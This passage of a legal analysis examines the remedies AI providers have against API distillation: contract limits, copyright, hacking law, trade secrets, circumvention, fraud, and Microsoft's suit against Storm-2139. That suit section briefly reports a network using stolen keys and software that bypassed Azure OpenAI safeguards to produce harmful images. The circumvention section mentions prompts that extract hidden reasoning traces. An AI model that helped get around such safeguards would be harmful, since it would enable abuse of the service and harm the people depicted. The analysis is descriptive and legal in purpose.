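The provider also has to prove a loss. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can recover lost profits, and neither owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The terms make an exception for certain claims by third parties, but not for a customer who trains a competing model. If the provider in the example used these terms, it could recover the $100,000 in false discounts, but nothing for customers who switched to the lab's model, and never more than $150,000. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects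 OpenAI much better, because it allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions and lifts the cap for wilful misconduct.

Anthropic could try to get around its own cap on damages. California law governs its contracts with most customers outside Europe, and in 2025 the California Supreme Court ruled on a similar limit in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*. A manufacturer had allegedly copied a client's barbecue sauce and offered the copy to the supermarket chain that sold the original. The court held that a contract can't limit damages for deliberately injuring someone, but can limit them for a simple breach of contract. Anthropic would therefore have a better chance of avoiding the cap if it could prove fraud as well as a breach.

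A provider's terms could also set in advance the amount a user owes for a breach. The terms of X, the social network, charge $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day. California courts generally enforce such a clause between businesses if the amount was reasonable at the time of the contract. With a similar charge for bulk collection, an AI provider would not have to prove how much its answers helped a competitor.

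### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

Even a well-drafted contract may fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's lawsuit against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts from X. He ruled that X couldn't use its terms to create a private copyright system for posts that its users owned. He rejected X's claims about access to its computers because X hadn't plausibly alleged any harm to them.

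A distillation defendant would certainly cite *X Corp. v. Bright Data* because AI providers, like X, don't claim ownership of the text but restrict how people can copy and use it. But Bright Data collected posts that X had put on the open web, while the reseller in the example logged in, accepted a contract and received answers generated at its request.

An older case favours the provider. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed copyright didn't protect the listings. The court reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only those who accept it. Not all courts follow this reasoning. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions.

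A court might or might not enforce a ban on competing models. Rules against false identities, resale and evading usage limits are more likely to be enforced because they concern access to the service, so a provider should include them in its claim. Alsup's ruling suggests that the provider should also document any harm to its systems.

### Where a judgment counts

OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to private arbitration, after trying to settle them for 60 and 45 days respectively. Both can still go straight to court for an order to stop the abuse.

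Arbitration awards are generally easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. The United States, China and Singapore have all joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. No treaty in force does the same for American court judgments in China, although Chinese courts have enforced a few since 2017. But an award generally binds only those who agreed to arbitrate. In the example, that means the reseller, which may have little money and could close its company.

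The provider could sue the lab in China instead. China's unfair competition law, as revised in 2025, prohibits businesses from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by bypassing technical protections. American providers don't appear to have tested this law in court. Anthropic would have to explain to a Chinese court how it lost business in a country where it refuses to sell, and show the court its logs.

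### Computer misuse

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but the court held that he hadn't broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database and the court treated access as something a person either has or doesn't have.

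A company that uses its own verified account is authorised to access the service. It may breach its contract by training a competing model on the answers, but after *Van Buren* a provider would struggle to call that hacking. The position is less clear for the reseller, which got working accounts by lying about who it was. The Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can make access unauthorised.

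Collectors may also cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that hiQ probably hadn't broken the hacking law by scraping LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. The ruling doesn't help collectors much, because a commercial API requires an account. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by having contractors create fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

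*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is more useful to providers. Power ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together, and it collected data from Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its network address. Power switched addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms wasn't enough by itself to violate the hacking law, but that Power had no authorisation after it received the letter.

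A provider that wants to use this ruling should therefore write to the operator by name, withdraw permission for all future access, and keep proof of delivery, as well as closing the accounts. If the reseller in the example then opened another 200 accounts, the provider would have a much stronger claim over those than over the original ones. It would have to show that the same operator opened them, which takes the same kind of evidence as attributing a campaign.

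The provider usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year to bring a private claim. The cost of investigating can count, as it did for Facebook, whose staff spent many hours investigating Power. But the damages can be small; Facebook eventually received about $80,000, along with an order that kept Power off its service. The lab would be harder to sue than the reseller, because the provider would have to prove that the lab knowingly took part in the unauthorised access.

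### Copyright

Copyright gives the provider little help with ordinary answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. The case concerned an image for which Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had also concluded that a prompt alone doesn't usually give the user enough control to count as the author.

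OpenAI and Anthropic also assign their rights in the answers, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so a reseller that breaks them may never own the answers. Anthropic could then argue that it had kept the copyright, but that argument would fail if no copyright exists.

A provider would be in a stronger position if a collector obtained text written by people, such as a long set of hidden instructions. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross's use of legal summaries to train a competing research tool was not fair use. Ross had asked for a licence and been refused, and another company then sold it material based on the summaries. This closely resembles buying a model's answers from a reseller, except that human editors had written the summaries. Ross appealed the ruling.

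The answer may differ in other countries. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the copyright in an image made with an AI tool belonged to the man who had used the tool, not to its developer. A Chinese lab might use the same reasoning to claim that it, or its reseller, owns the model's outputs.

### Trade secrets

American trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Someone who acquires the information by "improper means" can be liable without having signed a contract, so the provider could use this law against the lab as well as the reseller.

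The best-known case on bulk querying is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife's website gave anyone a life insurance quote for free. Competitors hired a hacker whose software collected more than 43 million quotes, then used those quotes to run their own service. A federal appeals court held that the collection could be improper even though each quote was public, because a person working by hand could never have gathered so many. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets.

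Compulife's quotes came from a finished database, and taking enough of them reproduced a large part of it. A language model writes new text for each prompt, so even 5 million answers aren't pieces of a stored collection, which weakens a comparison that is attractive for AI providers. The provider would have to say exactly what the secret was, and a judge probably wouldn't accept "the way our model thinks". Anthropic's contract doesn't help, since it classifies the answers as the customer's confidential information.

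Hidden reasoning traces are the best candidate because the provider withholds them. Reconstructed reasoning would be a weaker candidate because it may differ from the hidden trace.

The collector's methods also matter, because federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper means, but not reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works). A company that pays for answers under its own name could argue that distillation is reverse engineering. The false companies in the example would greatly weaken that defence for the reseller, and for the lab if it knew about them.

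Trade secret law also reaches furthest abroad. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Motorola collect damages for the worldwide sales of radios that Hytera, a Chinese company, had made using stolen secrets, because Hytera had marketed the radios in the United States. A foreign lab that promotes its model to American customers could face the same argument.

### Getting around technical barriers

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act, without proof of loss. If the court counted each false account in the example as a separate act, the reseller would owe between $40,000 and $500,000.

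The provider would have to show that the barrier protects a copyrighted work. The answers probably don't qualify, though it might point to its software instead. It would also have to show that the reseller circumvented the barrier. In 2004 a federal court in New York decided that using someone else's valid password wasn't circumvention, because it was like opening a lock with a borrowed key. A reseller with accounts under names it invented could make a similar argument. A prompt that gets past the protection on hidden traces looks more like circumvention, but the provider would still have to show that copyright covers the traces.

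Google is already using this law against another kind of bulk collection. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, which sells data copied from Google's search results, alleging that SerpApi had bypassed a system designed to prevent the copying. Search results contain photographs and other works by people, so Google doesn't have the authorship problem it would have with Gemini's answers.

### Fraud

The reseller's lies are easier to prove than most of these claims. To win a civil fraud case, a provider must show that someone knowingly lied to it, that it reasonably relied on the lie, and that it suffered a loss as a result.

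In the example, the provider lost $100,000 by giving discounts to start-ups that didn't exist. It could also argue that it would have refused the accounts if it had known who was behind them. The reseller might reply that a company that accepts any name without checking hasn't relied on the name. Identity checks therefore help the provider show that it relied on what customers told it, as well as making false accounts harder to open.

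The Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) makes it harder for a reseller that lied about its identity but paid full price to defeat criminal fraud charges by arguing that nobody lost money. In that case, a contractor won bridge-painting work in Philadelphia by lying about one of its suppliers. It did the work, but the court held that obtaining money through an important lie can be fraud even if the victim suffers no overall financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that a model's answers count as property, and only they can bring criminal charges.

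Stolen cards and keys make a case much simpler, since the cardholder or customer can confirm the theft.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A lawsuit Microsoft filed on 19 December 2024 shows what a company can win when credentials are stolen. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. They belonged to a network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, that used stolen API keys to get into customers' accounts on its Azure OpenAI service. Some members built software that bypassed the safeguards, others supplied access to it, and users then made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

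Microsoft relied on the hacking law, the ban on circumvention, trademark law, a law against organised crime and several state-law claims. The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order and let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure also produced evidence, and members of the group began to argue about who was to blame. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but didn't name them because of possible criminal investigations.

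The provider in the example could use a similar approach against the reseller if some of the API keys the reseller used were stolen. It could ask an American court to seize the reseller's .com or .net domain, because a company in Virginia runs both registries. This would work even if the reseller never came to court. But the reseller could move to a domain that American courts don't control, and the lab would keep the answers it had bought.

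Storm-2139 sold access and images, and Microsoft didn't accuse it of distillation. The case therefore supports action against resellers that use stolen credentials, but has no bearing on whether a paying customer can train a model on the answers.

### Why providers haven't sued over distillation

By early December 2026, none of the three providers appears to have sued anyone over distillation itself. *License to Distill*, an analysis published by the investment firm Variant, treats Anthropic's use of "illicitly" in February as effectively a claim that distilling a competitor's model is illegal. Gizmodo is more cautious about that accusation and a later one, noting that Anthropic alleged a breach of its terms but nothing definitely illegal.

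A provider has good reasons to hesitate before suing to enforce a ban on training competing models. It would have to hand over evidence about how it detects collectors, and might win little more than the price of the answers. If a court struck down the ban, every customer would know. A broad victory could also be awkward, because AI companies are defending their own right to train on other people's work. A provider could avoid most of these problems by suing over false accounts or stolen keys instead, since it wouldn't need to argue that training was wrong.

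### Objections to the clauses

Critics object that the clauses restrict competition. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to build competing products or services, and because Claude can do many kinds of office work, many products could count as competing. A start-up that writes its software with Claude could breach the terms as soon as Anthropic enters the same market. California has an unusually strict law against contracts that stop people from doing business, but in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) the state's Supreme Court held that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of restrictions between businesses instead of rejecting them automatically. A narrow ban on training competing models would probably survive more easily than a ban on building competing products in general.

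The clauses can also discourage research. None of the three contracts has a general exemption for universities. OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't apply once the customer distributes the model, but researchers often publish their models so that others can check their work. A cautious university lawyer might forbid a project that no provider would have complained about.

Providers tolerate much of this work, which leads to complaints that they enforce their rules selectively. A researcher can't know whether that tolerance will last if, for example, a small project becomes a successful company. Selective enforcement can also hurt the provider. hiQ argued that LinkedIn had known about its scraping for years and had given up the right to object, and the judge thought the argument strong enough to go to trial. OpenAI tries to prevent this by stating in its consumer terms that a delay in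 enforcing a rule doesn't waive it.

The rules also mainly constrain the people who obey them. A company with a legal department may avoid training even a small internal model on Claude's answers, while a collector with 3,500 false accounts ignores the contract. One commenter on Hacker News called the providers "completely helpless" to stop a practice that already happens on a massive scale.

The same discussion quotes what appears to be Anthropic's own defence, which is that customers who train competing models on Claude's answers are using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors, and that other software companies also expect customers not to use a service to undermine it. This is reasonable, since many business software contracts contain similar bans, customers can choose another supplier, and Anthropic lets them ask for permission. But the comparison is imperfect because Claude,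 unlike a payroll program, writes text that customers can use for almost anything.

The defence is strongest when a competitor collects millions of answers to train a general-purpose model. It doesn't justify Google's broad wording or the lack of a research exemption. Providers could limit the ban to large-scale training of competing general-purpose models and give written permission for academic work. They would keep most of their protection, because they could still close accounts and enforce the rules against false identities.

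### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What the provider must prove | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | A breach; Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief | Works everywhere, but only on the provider's own service |
| Damages for breach of contract | That the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss; that copyright law doesn't displace the claim | Fairly good against a reseller with assets, through arbitration; poor against a lab that never agreed |
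| Damages for inducing a breach | That the lab knew about the contract and intended the breach, or knew it was almost certain | Poor, because the evidence and assets are mostly abroad |
| Damages or a court order under the hacking law | Access without permission, most clearly after a written ban, and usually $5,000 in losses | The law covers attacks on American computers from abroad, but an order is hard to enforce there |
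| Copyright damages | A human author, ownership and copying | Depends on each country's law; poor for ordinary answers |
| Trade secret damages or a court order | A specific secret, reasonable protection and improper means | The best legal basis, if part of the conduct took place in the United States; collecting still requires assets within reach |
| Damages for circumvention | A copyrighted work behind a technical barrier, and an act that got around it | Uncertain, and hard to collect |
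| Damages for fraud | A deliberate lie, reasonable reliance and a loss | Similar to other court judgments; police cooperation may help in a criminal case |
| Seizing a website | Strong evidence of unlawful conduct, such as the use of stolen keys, and a need for urgent action | Works against foreign operators whose web addresses depend on American companies |
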